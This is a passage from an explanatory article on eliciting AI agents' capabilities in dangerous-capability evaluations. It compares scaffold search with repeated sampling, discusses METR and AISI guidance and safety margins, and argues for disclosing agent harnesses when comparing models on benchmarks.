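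The search tasks should still resemble the tasks the evaluator cares about. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an optimiser spent four rounds changing Claude Code on three system-optimisation tasks. The improvements carried over to other tasks of that kind and to another model, but produced no clear gain on unrelated kinds of research.

### Search for a scaffold, or just try again?

An evaluator could instead spend the money for a scaffold search on more attempts with the existing scaffold, the alternative that did so well against code evolution. Wang and colleagues compared the two on Terminal-Bench, allowing five attempts per task and counting a task as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's own tests. Repeated attempts with the starting scaffold solved 82.0 percent of tasks on average, and the attempts from five rounds of AHE solved 79.0 percent. When each attempt could build on a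 summary of the previous one, the figure was 87.1 percent.

When the model had no access to the tests and had to choose among its own five attempts, repeated sampling reached 72.3 percent. AHE's last version scored 67.4 percent, slightly below the 68.2 percent from a single attempt with the starting scaffold.

The comparison leaves out that an evaluator pays for a scaffold search once and can use the result on any number of new tasks, while repeated sampling costs five times as much on every task. This advantage depends on the improvements carrying over to new tasks, and Wang and colleagues found no sign that they did.

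Wang and colleagues also found that changing the scaffold helped a great deal on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar visual games whose rules the agent has to discover. Scores measure how efficiently the agent plays compared with people. Letting the agent write its own memory, skills and tools during a game raised Claude Opus 4.8's score across the 25 public games from 43.3 to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. Memory alone accounted for less than half of the gain for each model.

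Wang and colleagues suggest that a better scaffold would help little on Terminal-Bench, because a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks the models can solve. The games are harder and less familiar, and they give the agent detailed feedback. For evaluations like these, an evaluator has reason to include a scaffold that the model is allowed to rewrite as it works.

### What the guidance asks for

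METR's example guidelines (2024) treat elicitation as a search. An evaluator improves the agent on a development set of tasks, then scores it on a separate test set. The score should represent what the model could do with a plausible amount of further work, not just how one configuration performs, because people who pose a risk may fine-tune the model, prompt it differently or modify it in other ways.

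The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, takes a similar approach in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The protocol lists prompts, tools, multiple attempts, agent scaffolds and groups of agents as techniques to consider, but doesn't specify a particular scaffold or a minimum number of configurations. AISI asks researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, avoid data leakage, fix egregious failures, and report techniques that didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat them.

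These requirements cover much of the staged search, but an evaluator could follow them and still put all the effort into one elaborate scaffold. Requiring at least one minimal and one elaborate candidate would prevent this with little extra work.

AISI also relates elicitation to the resources of different attackers, who vary in skill, expertise and computing power. These resources help define which configurations an evaluator should search. An attacker with little money can't run a large group of agents for days, while a well-funded one can build custom tools and pay for hundreds of attempts. The best configuration may differ between the two, so an evaluator may need to run a separate search for each, or at least choose a separate configuration for each.

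### A search can't prove a maximum

Even the best result of a long search is only a lower bound on the highest achievable performance, so the evaluator has to estimate how much higher that performance might be.

METR (2024) suggests adding a safety margin to the measured capability. The margin allows for improvements by the developer before the next evaluation and by outsiders, particularly if they steal the model's weights. METR ran preliminary experiments with agents based on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to estimate how much capability a modest further effort would add. Those models are far weaker than today's, so evaluators need new measurements to set the size of a margin, but the method still applies.

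A margin can also go out of date. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that better scaffolding could make a model much more dangerous after its developer has released it openly, and that no developer can match the efforts of the whole research community. It recommends forecasting such improvements and monitoring them with further elicitation. A search log makes this easier because the evaluator can rerun the best old configurations alongside new ones and measure the improvement.

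The same log helps the evaluator decide when to stop. If the true pass rates of the available configurations have a standard deviation of three points, the best of four will be about 3.1 points above average, the best of twelve 4.9 and the best of fifty 6.7. Going from four to twelve adds 1.8 points, and going from twelve to fifty adds about the same amount but takes more than four times as many trials. These figures assume that the evaluator can identify the best configuration, which becomes harder as the list grows. A new kind of scaffold can also produce a larger gain than these figures predict, as OpenAI's internal tools did when they raised o3-mini's score by 22 points.

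The staged search described above takes 3,600 attempts, compared with 6,000 to run the original twelve configurations once on all 500 tasks. At the $1.92 per task that Vals AI lists for Claude Opus 4.8 in mini-SWE-agent, the staged search would cost about $6,900. Tasks that take hours or days would cost far more. METR describes its guidelines as an attempt to balance safety against cost. A smaller search is reasonable when even a large underestimate wouldn't change the decision. If a model scores 5 percent and the level of concern is 60 percent, four varied candidates may be enough. If the score is close to the level of concern, a few points could change the decision, so the full search is worth paying for.

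### When one fixed scaffold is the better choice

A search suits an evaluator who wants to know the most one model can do. An evaluator comparing models may prefer to run them all in the same scaffold. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues accept only two kinds of comparison on long tasks. Either every model runs in one specified scaffold, or the evaluator varies both models and scaffolds in a grid and reports how much each contributes. The smallest valid grid has two models and two scaffolds, with the tasks, limits and grading held constant.

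A proposed "Harness Card" would accompany every benchmark entry and describe the agent's scaffold: its running environment and limits, tools, context handling, control flow, logs, checks on the agent's work, and permissions. Readers could use the card to see whether two scores differ because of the model or because one agent had more steps or better tools. Developers could still use any scaffold design.

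Zhang and colleagues ran each configuration in the grid twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, at a total cost of $215.79. The improved scaffold compressed the history, simplified the tools and retried failed calls. The full scaffold added self-checks and the ability to return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
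| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The full scaffold was best for every model, so an evaluator who tested only that one would have found the highest score. But the minimal scaffold had handicaps that a plain loop can avoid. It kept wordy tool descriptions, and like the other two scaffolds it stopped after 50 steps, whereas mini-SWE-agent averaged 141 steps on hard tasks with one model.

GPT-5.4 came first with the minimal scaffold, Kimi K2.6 with the improved one, and GLM-5.1 with the full one, so the top model on a leaderboard would depend on which scaffold it used. Several of these leads are too small to trust. If reruns varied as much as in other studies, two equally good models would typically differ by two or three points here. The two runs of each configuration never differed by more than one point, although a gap of three or four would be normal, so the grid may understate the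 noise.

The choice of scaffold affected scores more than the choice of model, which changed them by at most five points within a scaffold. This is partly because Zhang and colleagues chose three models that had scored within a point of one another on a coding leaderboard.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that any standard scaffold suits some models better than others. A leaderboard could add a second score for each model's best known configuration, but every model would need the same search budget. A developer who tries fifty scaffolds for its own model and one for a competitor's will usually get a higher score for its own, even if the two models are equally good.
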